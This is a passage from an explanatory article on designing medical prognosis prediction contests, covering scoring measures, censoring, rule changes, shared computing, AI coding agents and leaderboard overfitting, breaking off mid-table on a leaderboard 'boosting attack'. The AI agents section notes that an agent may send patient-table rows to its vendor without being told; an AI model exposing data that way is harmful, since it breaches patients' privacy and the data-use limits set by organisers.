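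The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs that are ranked correctly, with pairs tied in risk counting as half. A pair is comparable if one patient died and the other was still under observation at a later time. This example has twelve comparable pairs. B and F are not comparable because F was last seen two months before B died. X ranks ten of the twelve pairs correctly and scores 0.833.

The **Brier score** is (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the predicted risk and yᵢ is 1 for a death and 0 for a survivor. Lower scores are better. *Scaling Survival Analysis in Healthcare with Federated Survival Forests* (2023) gives 0.25 as the score for random guessing, which is also the score for predicting a 50% risk for everyone. That is a lenient standard when the outcome is rare. In RADCURE's test set, predicting the average risk of 13.7% for every patient would score 0.118.

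**Calibration** compares predicted risks with what happened, usually within groups of patients with similar predictions. Six patients are too few to divide into groups, but we can still compare the total numbers of expected and actual deaths. X's predicted risks add up to 2.5 expected deaths, and two patients died.

The last column below shows what happens if X's developers halve all its risks.

| Measure | X | Y | X with risks halved |
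|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| C-index | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.132 | 0.098 | 0.175 |
| Expected deaths (two occurred) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Y has the higher AUROC because it perfectly separates the patients who died within two years from those who survived. X has the higher C-index because Y ranks B, who died at 30 months, lowest. Halving the predicted risks doesn't change the rankings, so the error shows up only in the Brier score and calibration.

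### What censoring does to the scores

Suppose C moved away at 12 months, so nobody at the hospital knows that she died at 20 months. If the organisers drop her from the yes/no measures, X's AUROC rises from 0.875 to 1, because its only ranking mistake involved her. Its average precision also rises to 1, and its Brier score improves from 0.132 to 0.108. Among the remaining five patients, two deaths are expected and one is observed, so calibration looks worse than it was. The C-index still includes C's pair with A, who died before she left, but it excludes her pairs with the other four patients and rises to 0.875.

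The usual correction, weighting for censoring, counts each patient with a known outcome 1/G(t) times, where G(t) is the estimated chance of still being under observation at time t. One of five patients left at 12 months, so G is 0.8 afterwards and B, D, E and F each count as 1.25 patients. A died before anyone left and counts once. The weighted Brier score is 0.111, still well below 0.132, because the four patients given extra weight to replace C all survived two years. Over many patients such errors tend to cancel, provided that leaving is unrelated to health.

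*The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) describes Uno's version of the C-index, which weights each pair of patients by 1/G(t)², where t is the time of the earlier death and G(t) is the probability that a patient has not been censored by then. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) uses the same formula. G(t) is squared because both patients had to remain under observation until t. If G(t) has fallen to 0.05 by a late death, each pair in which that death is the earlier one counts 400 times, so Uno's version ignores deaths after a chosen time.

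Organisers must also decide which patients to use for estimating G. Sierra and colleagues found that one common program estimates it from the training set, which gave less stable scores in their data. The choice matters more after a date-based split, because the training patients have had longer follow-up than the test patients. Estimating G from the test set is safer in that case.

Yes/no measures need no weights if the organisers know every patient's status at the horizon. The C-index usually needs them because follow-up nearly always differs between patients. Kazmierski and colleagues used an unweighted C-index for RADCURE's secondary task.

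Using a single G for all patients assumes that they leave the study at random. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that G has to depend on age if older patients leave more often, and that none of the common measures is reliable if patients leave because of worsening health that nobody recorded.

### The case against relying on the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on survival prediction from 2023 to 2025. They judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit the paper's stated aim or made unsupported assumptions about censoring. A typical mismatch is aiming to predict survival times accurately but reporting only a C-index, which would stay the same if every predicted time were doubled.

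They also ran a simulation in which they knew every true event time. They used the same type of model throughout and strengthened the link between leaving the study and having the event. The true C-index fell only from 0.634 to 0.609, so the ranking barely changed. The Brier score averaged over follow-up rose from 0.090 to 0.245, which means the predicted probabilities became much worse. The usual estimates from censored data could even improve as a model's true performance declined.

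Evidence from real data is more mixed. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt three published models from outside medicine. For a model of hard-drive failure with a published C-index of 0.958, the observed risks exceeded the average predictions by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 at 36. A formal test detected miscalibration, but it was run on the data used to fit the model. In a direct test, they found no clear evidence that relying on the C-index would reverse the order of models.

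The name "C-index" also covers several formulas. Sierra and colleagues scored five models on 1,937 breast cancer patients. A neural network called DeepHit came first with 0.660 under Antolini's version, which compares two patients' predicted survival at the time the first of them dies. It came last with 0.591 under a version that first reduces each survival curve to a single number, while the other four models scored between 0.635 and 0.641. DeepHit's training rewards correct ordering in much the same way as Antolini's version, which probably explains why it scored well under that version.

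The reported C can also depend on the software. Sierra and colleagues note that one package, pysurvival, reports whichever is larger, C or 1 − C, so a model that ranks patients backwards and has a C of 0.30 would appear to score 0.70.

Defenders of the C-index argue that any bias from censoring affects all models tested on the same data equally, so comparisons remain fair. Lillelund and colleagues reply that the bias can differ between models that make different assumptions. The defence is stronger in a challenge than in the wider literature, because the organisers score every entry on the same patients with the same script. The C-index is a reasonable way to rank entries if doctors will use the model to decide whom to see first. But if doctors will use it to offer milder treatment to patients whose risk is below 10%, the organisers also need to score the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

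### How the measure changed the order in RADCURE

RADCURE ranked entries by AUROC. The second-place entry had higher average precision than the fourth-place entry but a lower C-index.

| Rank | Entry | AUROC | Average precision | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multitask model, medical record and tumour volume | 0.823 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| 2 | Logistic regression and Cox model, medical record and tumour volume | 0.816 | 0.502 | 0.746 |
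| 4 | Multitask model, medical record only | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.785 |

AUROC measures how well a model predicts death within two years, while the C-index measures how well it predicts the order of deaths over the whole follow-up. But nearly three-quarters of the deaths in the test set came within two years, so a gap this large needs another explanation.

The second-ranked entry used logistic regression for the two-year risk and a separate Cox model, a standard survival method, for the lifetime risk. The third- and twelfth-ranked entries did the same. The C-indices of these three entries were 0.070, 0.060 and 0.021 below their AUROCs, in order of rank. For the other nine entries, the drop was never more than 0.022. Much of the disagreement between second and fourth place therefore probably comes from the weaker Cox model. Organisers who want to judge a single model should require all its scores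 to come from the same predictions.

Across all twelve entries, Kazmierski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between AUROC and average precision and 0.82 between AUROC and the C-index. They call this good agreement, and it is enough to tell strong entries from weak ones, but it did not determine the order of the top entries.

### Scoring for a medical decision: PhysioNet 2023

AUROC gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking. In PhysioNet's 2023 challenge on coma after cardiac arrest, wrongly predicting a poor outcome was much worse than other mistakes, because doctors may then withdraw life support from someone who would have recovered. Reyna and colleagues cite professional guidelines that call for a false-positive rate of 5% or less.

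They therefore scored each model by the share of poor outcomes it detected while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the patients who recovered well:

Score = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of patients with poor outcomes whom the model flagged, and FN is the number it missed. The organisers set a separate threshold for each hospital and then added up the counts.

Suppose a hospital has 40 patients who recovered well and 60 who did not, and the limit allows two false alarms. The organisers go down the list from the highest predicted risk and stop just before the third patient who recovered well. If they have passed 33 of the 60 patients with poor outcomes, the hospital contributes 33 detected cases and 27 missed cases, a detection rate of 0.55. The order of the remaining patients does not affect the result.

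Teams had to submit predictions at 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours, but only the 72-hour predictions counted. Reyna and colleagues say this is because changes in brain activity over time carry information, and because early predictions are more likely to be self-fulfilling.

The score has two weaknesses. The organisers choose each threshold using the test outcomes, which a hospital could not do with new patients. The false-positive rate might exceed 5% if the threshold were fixed beforehand. The score also depends heavily on a few patients. At a hospital where fewer than 20 patients recovered well, the 5% limit allows no false alarms, so one recovered patient with a high predicted risk can determine the threshold for everyone there.

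The published rules also contain errors. The text describes a true-positive rate, but the formula's denominator is printed as FP + FN, where FP is the number of false alarms. The rules specify the "largest" threshold that meets the limit, but if a higher threshold flags fewer patients, the lowest one is needed. The text allows a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, while the formula requires less than 5%. At a hospital with 20 good recoveries, the text would therefore permit one false alarm and the formula none. The rules do name the function in the scoring script that calculates the result, so participants can check the calculation there.

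### Taking age out of the score: PhysioNet 2026

In the trial phase of PhysioNet's 2026 contest, a score equal to the patient's age divided by 100 ranked above every model that used the sleep recordings. Older people are much more likely to develop cognitive impairment, so a plain AUROC mostly rewarded models for ranking older patients above younger ones. Doctors already know a patient's age, and the organisers wanted to find out what the sleep recording adds.

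Their **age-conditioned AUROC** compares only patients of similar age:

Pr(zᵢ ≥ zⱼ | i positive, j negative, |aᵢ − aⱼ| ≤ 2)

Here z is the predicted risk and a is age in years. Nejedly and colleagues, who submitted the age-only entry, say this measure decides the official ranking. Their later model, which combined age with 22 sleep measurements, had an ordinary AUROC of 0.770 on the validation set but an age-conditioned score of 0.554. Its accuracy was 0.911, but labelling everyone healthy would achieve between 0.85 and 0.95 if 5–15% of patients were positive.

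Age alone would score slightly above chance on the new measure, not at chance as Nejedly and colleagues write, because a two-year age gap still carries some information about risk. If risk rises by a tenth with each year of age, and all ages are equally common, age alone would score about 0.53. A result of 0.554 is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from sleep.

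The formula as printed also mishandles ties. Because it uses ≥, a model that gave everyone the same risk would score 1. Counting each tie as half, as in the usual AUROC, would give that model 0.5.

The second measure, the **prevalence-based reward**, scores yes/no predictions. For each patient, let p be the share of training patients of about the same age who are positive. PhysioNet awards 1/p − 1 points for a true positive, 1/(1 − p) − 1 for a true negative and −1 for either error, then averages the points over the patients.

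| Share positive at that age | True positive | True negative | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.02 | −1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 | −1 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 0.43 | −1 |

If 10% of patients at a given age are positive, labelling everyone positive earns an average of 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Labelling everyone negative earns 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 × 1, which is also 0. A perfect model earns 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 1. At any age, the average reward is the share of positive patients identified plus the share of negative patients identified, minus 1. The best strategy is to label a patient positive whenever their risk is above average for their age.

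The large reward for finding a rare case encourages teams to look for younger patients at risk, as the organisers intended. It also makes a missed case count nine times as much as a false alarm at 10% prevalence and 49 times as much at 2%. These ratios depend only on prevalence, and a clinic might choose quite different ones.

These results hold only if the hidden hospital has the same prevalence as the training set. Suppose 10% of training patients of a certain age are positive, but 15% of patients that age at the hidden hospital are. Labelling them all positive would score 0.50, and a perfect model would score 1.44. If only 5% were positive, labelling them all positive would score −0.50. Differences of this size are realistic, since overall prevalence at the three training hospitals ranged from 6.5% to 16.3%. Calculating p from the test patients would remove the problem.

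Removing age suits a contest about the value of sleep recordings, but is less suitable for choosing a model for clinical use, where age is a legitimate and readily available predictor. Organisers with that aim could keep the ordinary AUROC and report how much each entry improves on an age-only baseline.

### Scoring across groups of patients

A good overall score can hide poor performance in one group. Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, hosted a competition on survival after blood stem-cell transplants whose ranking penalised uneven performance across racial groups. According to a participant's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers calculate a C-index within each racial group, take the mean and subtract the standard deviation. A team at the Erdős Institute reported a score of 0.653.

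Suppose one model scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 in three groups, and another scores 0.65 in all three. The first model has the higher mean, 0.667, but after the deduction its score is 0.620, below the second model's 0.650.

The formula can also reward making a model worse. With group scores of 0.72, 0.60 and 0.60, a model earns 0.583. If the 0.72 falls to 0.62 and the other scores stay the same, the model earns 0.597, although no patient has benefited. Reporting the lowest group score would avoid this, but that score may come from a small group and vary widely by chance.

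A C-index calculated within each group also misses errors between groups. A model could overstate the risk of everyone in one group without lowering its score, because it would still rank people correctly within the group. Checking calibration in each group would reveal the error. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a group-conditional C-index as another fairness measure.

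### What the protocol should settle before launch

| Decision | What to write down | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Index date, horizon, labelling rule and exclusions | Organisers can change who counts as a case |
| Prediction | One probability per patient, from one model | Teams use a different model for each measure |
| Ranking measure | One formula, with the script and software version | Two programs give different results |
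| Equal risks | Half a point for a tied pair | A constant prediction may score too well |
| Thresholds | Who sets them, and whether the limit itself is allowed | One patient changes the result |
| Censoring | Weights, how to estimate them, and the last time that counts | A few late deaths dominate |
| Hospitals or groups | Whether to pool patients or average the scores | The largest or smallest site has unexpected influence |
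| Missing predictions | A fixed substitute value, or disqualification | Teams skip difficult patients |
| Final entry | Whether the team chooses it or its best score counts | Extra entries become extra chances to win |
| Tied entries | Number of decimal places and the next criterion | Organisers break the tie after seeing the names |
| Eligibility | Who is too close to the organisers to compete | Some entrants know more about the data |
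| Corrections | Who decides, and when entries get new scores | Changes appear to favour someone |

PhysioNet ranked its 2025 entries by their mean score across three sources of test data. This keeps the largest source from deciding the result, but it also gives the smallest source's score, including its chance variation, the same weight as the others. PhysioNet's 2026 rules bar members of the organisers' research groups and departments from officially taking part, even if they do not work with the organisers.

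Exact ties are rare when the measure uses many pairs of patients. RADCURE's test set had 66,641 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, so two different models would seldom get the same AUROC. Rounding makes ties much more common. If the organisers had rounded to two decimal places, the top two entries would have tied at 0.82. Their tie-break, average precision, would have kept the same winner but swapped seventh place with eighth, and eleventh with twelfth.

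ICBHI-CLASD's *Digital Health Challenge* (2026) compares scores at full precision and breaks ties in favour of the earlier valid submission. This rule settles every tie, but it rewards speed. Breaking ties with a second scoring measure is more relevant to patients, and submission time can be used if entries are still tied.

### Changing the rules after launch

PhysioNet runs a trial phase so that participants can find faults before the scores count. In February 2026, PhysioNet defined a positive patient as someone diagnosed three to seven years after the sleep study, and required at least seven years of data for negative patients. The scoring measure was the ordinary AUROC. In April, a participant asked about the measure in *Scoring metrics for this year's challenge* (Ivan H, 2026), and the organisers confirmed it but warned that it was likely to change.

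The PhysioNet Challenge organisers announced the new definition, data and measures on 3 June. They allowed about a week for comments before scoring official entries, and teams then had until late August. The organisers knew from the trial phase that the new measures would penalise models that relied on age. But they had not scored anyone on the test set, and every team had time to adapt.

Teams still had to update their code after the change, and their trial scores are not comparable with official ones because the patients and labels differ. The PhysioNet organisers' conference abstract still describes the three-to-seven-year window and the ordinary AUROC. Numbering each version of the rules would help readers tell which one applied to a given score.

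A change is usually harmless if the organisers make it before they see any test scores, apply it to every entry and leave teams time to respond. A later correction can also be harmless if it makes the script match the written rule. In *How is the score being evaluated?*, Hamm (2025) asked the organisers of another contest why an entry's score was 0.500000. They explained that the column showed only the AUC, and changed the script to display the overall score, which they confirmed was the average of AUC, sensitivity and specificity. But changing the written rule to match a faulty script could alter who deserved to win.

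If organisers find a wrong outcome label after the deadline, they should correct it, rescore all the entries and publish both sets of results. PhysioNet keeps participants' code partly so that it can rescore entries if definitions change. If organisers decide after the deadline that another measure would have been better, they can report it alongside the original, but the original should still determine the winner.

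The two RADCURE papers describe the challenge's rules differently. In 2021, Kazmierski and colleagues wrote that all participants had agreed to fully specified rules before the challenge started. In 2023, they described the protocol as "predefined and updated" in response to participants' feedback. Both accounts could be true if the updates came before model development began. If they came later, their effect would depend on what changed and whether the organisers had seen any predictions. A dated list of changes would let readers judge that effect.

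## Giving participants computing power, code and support

Two teams can follow the same rules and still get different scores because one has faster computers or got a private answer from an organiser. Organisers can reduce these differences by giving every team the same computing power, code and information.

| Resource | Error it helps prevent | RADCURE, 2020 | PhysioNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
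| Shared computing | Scores that reflect a team's budget | Cluster with graphics processors | Organisers train and run every entry |
| Data-loading and scoring code | Accidental differences in preparing the data, and files that nobody can score | Code repository with an example model | Template entry |
| Baseline models | Crediting a complex method with what a simple variable supplies | Clinical facts, tumour volume and engineered image features | A working example that is not meant to score well |
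| Common message channel | Hints that reach only one team | Slack workspace | Public forum |

### Shared computing

Neural networks that analyse scans need far more computing power than models that use medical records. RADCURE's winning network had a single hidden layer of 128 units, small enough to train on a laptop. The seventh-placed entry analysed a three-dimensional block of each CT scan. Its developers tried 60 combinations of settings, with up to 200 passes through the training data for each. That much computation needs graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

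Kazmierski and colleagues put the data on a computing cluster at their institution and let all participants train on its GPUs. If only some teams had owned GPUs, a scan-based model might have scored poorly because its developers ran out of computing time. Shared access makes that a less likely explanation for the lower scores of the scan-based models. Teams still differed in how much effort they put into choosing settings. The winner tried 60 combinations, while the developers of the eighth-placed entry chose theirs by hand.

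An institutional cluster can keep patient data in one place, but admitting outsiders is harder because each needs an account. RADCURE limited entry to its own hospital group, and only four teams registered.

In PhysioNet's 2026 contest, teams develop models on their own computers and submit the training code, which the organisers run. PhysioNet offers a small training set of 1,103 recordings (214 GiB) and a large one of 6,600 (1.2 TiB). Both sets have about the same share of positive patients. At 100 megabits per second, the small set takes about 5 hours to download and the large one about 29. Teams can choose which set the organisers train on, so a team without much storage can develop its code on the small set and still have its final model trained on the large one. A team with its own cluster can still try many more designs before submitting.

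At the start of the official phase, 강태영 asked in *Clarification on Kaggle data structure and feature caching* where to find the large set, which the organisers were still working to post. Their launch announcement had given its size as 1.2 GB, about a thousandth of the true figure, an error that could mislead a team planning its storage.

### Runtime limits and the bill

Organisers who run participants' programs have to limit the running time. PhysioNet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for the 2025 Challenge* describes a rented Amazon machine with 16 virtual processors, 64 GB of memory and an optional GPU. PUMA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, for a contest on microscope images of melanoma, and ICBHI-CLASD, for the CardioAge contest, set much shorter time limits than PhysioNet's because their organisers only make predictions with models that the teams have already trained.

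| Contest | GPU memory | Time allowed | What the organisers run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2025 | 16 GB | 72 hours for training, 24 hours for the validation set | Training and prediction |
| PUMA | 16 GB | 2 hours of processor time | Prediction |
| CardioAge 2026 | 24 GB | 30 minutes | Prediction |

These limits exclude the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would fill a 16 GB GPU, leaving no memory for patient data. CardioAge also limits model files to 5 GB, or about 2.5 billion parameters. Such limits are reasonable if the aim is a model that an ordinary hospital can run. They make it harder to find out how much information the scans or signals contain, because a low score may only mean that no suitable model fitted within the limits.

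Limits on training time can also reduce how much data a team uses. If PhysioNet's 72-hour limit applied to the large 2026 set of 6,600 recordings, a program that handled one recording at a time would have 39 seconds for each. To finish in time, Xu trained on at most 1,200 recordings, chosen at random without regard to hospital or outcome. A sample of 1,200 would contain about 90 of the 498 positive patients. Organisers can avoid this by timing a full run of a realistic model before they set the limit, or by supplying precomputed summaries of the signals, which teams would otherwise recompute for every entry.

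Participants sometimes ask to do part of the computing themselves to save time. 祁原涛 (2026), in *Code Issue*, asked whether a team could upload data that it had already converted to a faster format. PhysioNet refused, partly to give teams a "more even playing field". Champetier (2025), in *Rules submission*, asked about doing nine of ten passes through the data at home and only the last on the organisers' machine. The organisers replied that this would fail their checks, because the submitted code would learn little from the training data. However, PhysioNet allows teams to start from a model trained on outside data, so a well-funded team can still benefit from a lot of earlier computing.

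Providing computing power can be expensive. Suppose a suitable machine rents for $1.20 an hour and each entry uses the full 96 hours allowed for training and validation in 2025. Each entry would then cost about $115, and the 513 scored entries that Bao and Chatterjee counted in 2026 would cost about $59,000. Programs that finish early would reduce this, while failed runs and storage would add to it. One way to save money is to make teams request a GPU if their software does not appear to benefit from one, as the prediction-contest platform CrunchDAO describes in its update *2026-W22* (2026).

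### Starter code and containers

Scoring code lets teams check their files before the deadline. bhklab's *UHN RADCURE Prognostic Modelling Challenge 2020* (2020), the contest's code repository, specifies a table with one row per patient. One column holds the probability of death within two years, another holds an overall risk, and the rest hold the probability of surviving to each month. A team could easily enter the probability of two-year survival instead of death by mistake, which would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20. Running the scoring code on predictions for training patients would expose the error.

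The instructions need the same care. bhklab asks for survival probabilities at months 0 to 24 (25 columns), but Kazmierski and colleagues describe months 0 to 23 (24 columns). A sample file that the scoring program accepts would show participants which format to use.

RADCURE's repository also contained code for processing the data, but teams could prepare the scans differently. One network used images resampled to 1 mm in every direction, while another used slices 3 mm apart, and the teams cut off very bright and very dark values at different points. Kazmierski and colleagues think both network design and image processing contributed to the differences in score. Organisers who want to compare network designs alone could ask each team for an extra entry using the standard processing.

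PhysioNet entries have to run on the organisers' computers, where a program may fail because a software library is missing or has a different version. A container prevents this by packaging the program with the libraries and system files it needs. PhysioNet uses Docker, a common program for making containers. Each team writes a short text file listing what to install, Docker builds the package from it, and the organisers run that package.

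PhysioNet supplies a Python template in which teams put their own methods in one file and leave the scripts that start training and prediction unchanged. They can build the container on their own computers and test it on a few recordings before submitting. The organisers try to return a score or an error message within 72 hours, and failed entries do not count against a team's limit. In the CardioAge contest, an invalid entry normally uses up one of a team's three attempts. This discourages careless submissions, but a newcomer with a good model can lose an attempt by leaving out a library.

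A program can also finish normally despite a serious mistake. Xu's program used different names for its heart-rate measurements during training and prediction. It could not match them, so it set them to 0.5 for every patient. The entry still scored 0.748, so the score alone did not reveal the problem. A template could reduce this risk by using the same function to prepare the data at both stages and by warning when an input has the same value for every patient.

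Xu also complained that the organisers returned neither the fitted model nor the training log. Because the program could fall back on a simpler version, Xu could not tell which version had produced the score, so the result is little help in deciding what to improve.

PUMA hides detailed logs from participants because a program could print the hidden labels into them. This risk arises only when the program can read hidden patients' data. Training needs only data that the teams already have, so if the training machine has no access to hidden data, organisers can safely return the log and the fitted model. Even a record of how long each run took, which CrunchDAO now provides, would have given Xu a clue.

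Example code may also narrow the range of methods that teams try. RADCURE's baseline used a program called PyRadiomics to measure the tumours, and so did every entry with engineered image features. Kazmierski and colleagues list this as a limitation. Several teams also treated missing values as a separate category, as the baselines did. Both choices are common elsewhere, so the examples may not have caused them. Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing two quite different examples, or by separating the code that loads the data from the code that builds a model.

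### What RADCURE's baselines revealed

Kazmierski and colleagues built three baseline models. One used age, sex, tumour stage and HPV status, and another used only the tumour's volume. The third started from 1,316 engineered image features, which are measurements of shape, brightness and texture calculated with fixed formulas. The organisers used a standard method to select the most informative ones. All three used logistic regression for two-year survival, so differences between their scores came mainly from their inputs.

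According to bhklab, participants received the scans first and the clinical data in a second phase. This gave teams time to build scan-based models before they could rely on age and stage. The table combines bhklab's baseline scores with the results for four entries. The last column shows the rank correlation between each model's predictions and tumour volume, which is 1 when both put patients in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

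| Model | Inputs | AUROC | Correlation with tumour volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tumour volume | 0.71 | 1, by construction |
| Baseline | Engineered image features | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | Age, sex, stage and HPV status | 0.74 | Not given |
| 12th place | Engineered image features | 0.716 | 0.85 |
| 9th place | Scan only, neural network | 0.766 | 0.22 |
| 4th place | Medical record | 0.798 | Not given |
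| 1st place | Medical record and tumour volume | 0.823 | Below 0.5 |

The twelfth-placed entry, which used tumour texture, did much better than guessing, but it ranked patients in nearly the same order as tumour volume and had about the same AUROC as the volume baseline. Some texture measures increase with the number of image points in a tumour, so a model can use them as an indirect measure of size. Without the volume baseline, the result would look like evidence that texture helps to predict survival, even though a doctor could get most of the same information from volume alone.

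The ninth-placed entry was the best of those that used only scans, and its weak correlation with volume suggests that it used information other than size. It beat the clinical baseline, but both entries that used only the medical record scored higher, at 0.798 and 0.779. Their developers had facts that the baseline left out, including the tumour's site, the patient's general fitness and the treatment. If the organisers had compared the scan model only with the clinical baseline, they could have concluded that scans were more informative than clinical data. A baseline should therefore include all the simple facts that participants receive.

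The first and fourth entries used the same type of model, and the one with tumour volume scored 0.025 higher. The second and third also shared a method, and using engineered features instead of volume alone lowered the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.808. These differences are small for a test set in which 103 patients died within two years, but neither comparison supports replacing volume with a more complex measurement.

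Kazmierski and colleagues also report that replacing volume in the winning model with features learned by a neural network reduced its AUROC to 0.766. In their results table, however, that is the score of the ninth-placed entry, which used no clinical data. The seventh-placed entry, which combined such a network with the medical record, scored 0.780. With either figure, replacing volume lowered the AUROC.

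The baseline scores should be read with some caution because the bhklab repository does not identify the patients used to calculate them. It lists 0.71 for the engineered-feature baseline, but the score on the test set must have been slightly higher. Kazmierski and colleagues say that one scan-based network failed to beat this baseline, and the weakest such network scored 0.717 on the test set, so the baseline must have scored at least that much. Organisers should score the baselines on the same hidden patients as the entries and publish both sets of scores together.

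In 2026, PhysioNet instead supplied an example that was "not designed to perform well". This shows teams how to use the data without steering them towards a method, but not how well a simple variable performs. Age alone topped the trial-phase ranking, and the organisers would have known this was possible if they had tested it before launch. They can run the same test on every obvious predictor, since each model takes only a few lines of code.

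### A common message channel

RADCURE's organisers used Slack, a group messaging service, for announcements, technical help and questions. PhysioNet uses a public forum and asks teams to email only if a question would reveal their method. It may then publish part of the answer if that would help everyone.

In March 2026, a participant listed 14 recordings that had no automated sleep annotations and asked whether this was a mistake. The organisers replied on the forum that those recordings lacked signals the annotation program needed, and that entries should be able to handle missing data. In the large training set, 70 of the 6,600 recordings lack these annotations. If the organisers had replied privately, only that participant's team would have known to prepare for similar gaps in the hidden data, and other teams might have taken the missing annotations for a download error.

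RADCURE's participants could talk on Slack and share learning resources, whereas PhysioNet forbids teams to publish their code or describe their methods during the contest, to encourage independent ideas. Sharing helps beginners but can make entries more alike. A reasonable compromise is to let teams discuss the data and software errors openly while keeping their models private.

Support also takes staff time. PhysioNet tells teams that it cannot debug their code and advises them to start submitting at least ten days before the official deadline. Each year, several teams wait until the last few days and have no time to fix a failed entry.

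### AI coding agents

Many participants now use AI agents to write their code. How well agents do in medical contests depends on the task and the system. *ReX-MLE* (2025) tested several agents on 20 medical imaging challenges, and most of their submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents reached the 99th percentile in a contest on detecting cancer in microscope images. The team reached only the 14th percentile in a contest on the progression of pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, which is much closer to a prognostic challenge. A single contest is weak evidence that agents do worse at prognosis in general.

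Agents can also reduce the work of building stronger baselines. Moris and Orlando (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, used one agent workflow on four medical imaging benchmarks without redesigning it for each, and it produced competitive models. The tasks involved outlining, classifying and detecting things in images, but not predicting survival. Organisers could still have an agent build a baseline from the training data before launch, then check its code for data leakage.

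Contest rules on AI agents vary. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, from the University of Wisconsin, describes them as "allowed and expected", but requires teams to check their output and disclose which tools they used. In a 2026 contest on children's speech, DrivenData bars tools that keep uploaded data, such as Codex and ChatGPT, but allows models that participants download and run themselves.

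It can be hard to decide when a participant who uses an AI coding assistant has shared the data. In *Clarification on AI coding assistants and Tournament Dataset access*, Kenny asked about this for a contest whose data only participants may see. The reply was that reasonable use involves no sharing unless someone puts the dataset in the model's context (the text it receives). But an agent can easily do this without being told to. If it prints the first few rows of a patient table to fix a loading error, those rows go to the company that runs the model. For hospital records, organisers should name the services that participants may use, or require agents to work on artificial patients in the same format. They could also install a coding model on the shared cluster, which would keep the records there and give every team the same tool, though perhaps a weaker one than the best commercial agents.

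Agents also make it much easier to try many models. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports that three agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments for a team that won a Kaggle contest in March 2026. NVIDIA sells GPUs for this kind of work, so the account may be a little flattering, but the number of experiments still matters. Suppose a team sets aside a fifth of RADCURE's training patients, including about 65 who died within two years. The best of 20 models that guess independently would score about 0.57 on them, and the best of 850 about 0.63. Real experiments resemble one another, so the inflation would be smaller, but a team that uses agents has even more reason to distrust its best score.

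## Limiting what participants learn from the leaderboard

Many contests have a leaderboard, a public ranking that organisers update while teams are still building their models. Organisers calculate the scores on patients whose data the teams cannot see, so teams learn how well their methods work on new people, and a very low score can expose a programming mistake. PhysioNet has found that teams do better the earlier they enter, and attributes this to having more time to learn from the scores. Early teams may also be more committed, so feedback may explain only part of the difference.

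Participants can also learn a little about the hidden outcomes from every score. Suppose a participant gives 749 of RADCURE's 750 test patients the same risk and gives the last one a higher risk. The AUROC will be 0.5049 if that patient died within two years and 0.4992 if not. A leaderboard that shows three decimal places would therefore let the participant work out that patient's outcome.

Teams can exploit leaderboard scores without meaning to. A team that keeps every change that raises its score will keep some that help only by chance on the patients used for scoring. Statisticians call it adaptive overfitting when a team uses repeated scores to fit a model to hidden data.

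### The best of many entries

Kazmierski and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of RADCURE's winner that implies a standard error of about 0.023. Suppose organisers use a test set the size of RADCURE's to score 500 equally good entries, close to the 513 that PhysioNet scored in 2026. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 3.04 standard errors, or about 0.07, above the true AUROC. A leading model with a true AUROC of 0.75 would therefore appear to score about 0.82.

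This calculation assumes that chance affects each entry separately. But organisers score all the entries on the same patients, and most models make errors on the same patients. If a young woman with a small tumour dies after three months, nearly every model will have ranked her risk too low. Her death lowers nearly all the scores together, so it does little to separate the leader from the rest.

If the chance errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

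m × SE × √(1 − ρ)

where SE is the standard error and m is the average maximum of that many independent draws, in standard deviations.

| Equally good entries | m | Inflation if ρ = 0 | Inflation if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.089 | 0.028 |

The 0.9 is only an illustration, but high correlations are realistic. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, repeatedly split the hidden data from a Kaggle contest in two and rescored the top 50 submissions. The scores mostly rose and fell together from split to split, which they attribute to related models making mistakes on roughly the same examples.

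Inflation is also smaller if the entries differ in quality, because a weak model needs much more luck to reach the top.

### Building a high score from random guesses

A participant can gain far more from a leaderboard by combining entries than by choosing the best of many. Blum and Hardt show this with a method they call the boosting attack, in which the participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than a coin toss and takes a majority vote among them.

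Suppose the hidden test set has seven patients, and patients 1, 4 and 7 will die. A participant who knows nothing about them submits five sets of random predictions and sees only how many in each set were correct.

| Submission | Patients predicted to die | Correct out of 7 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | Yes |
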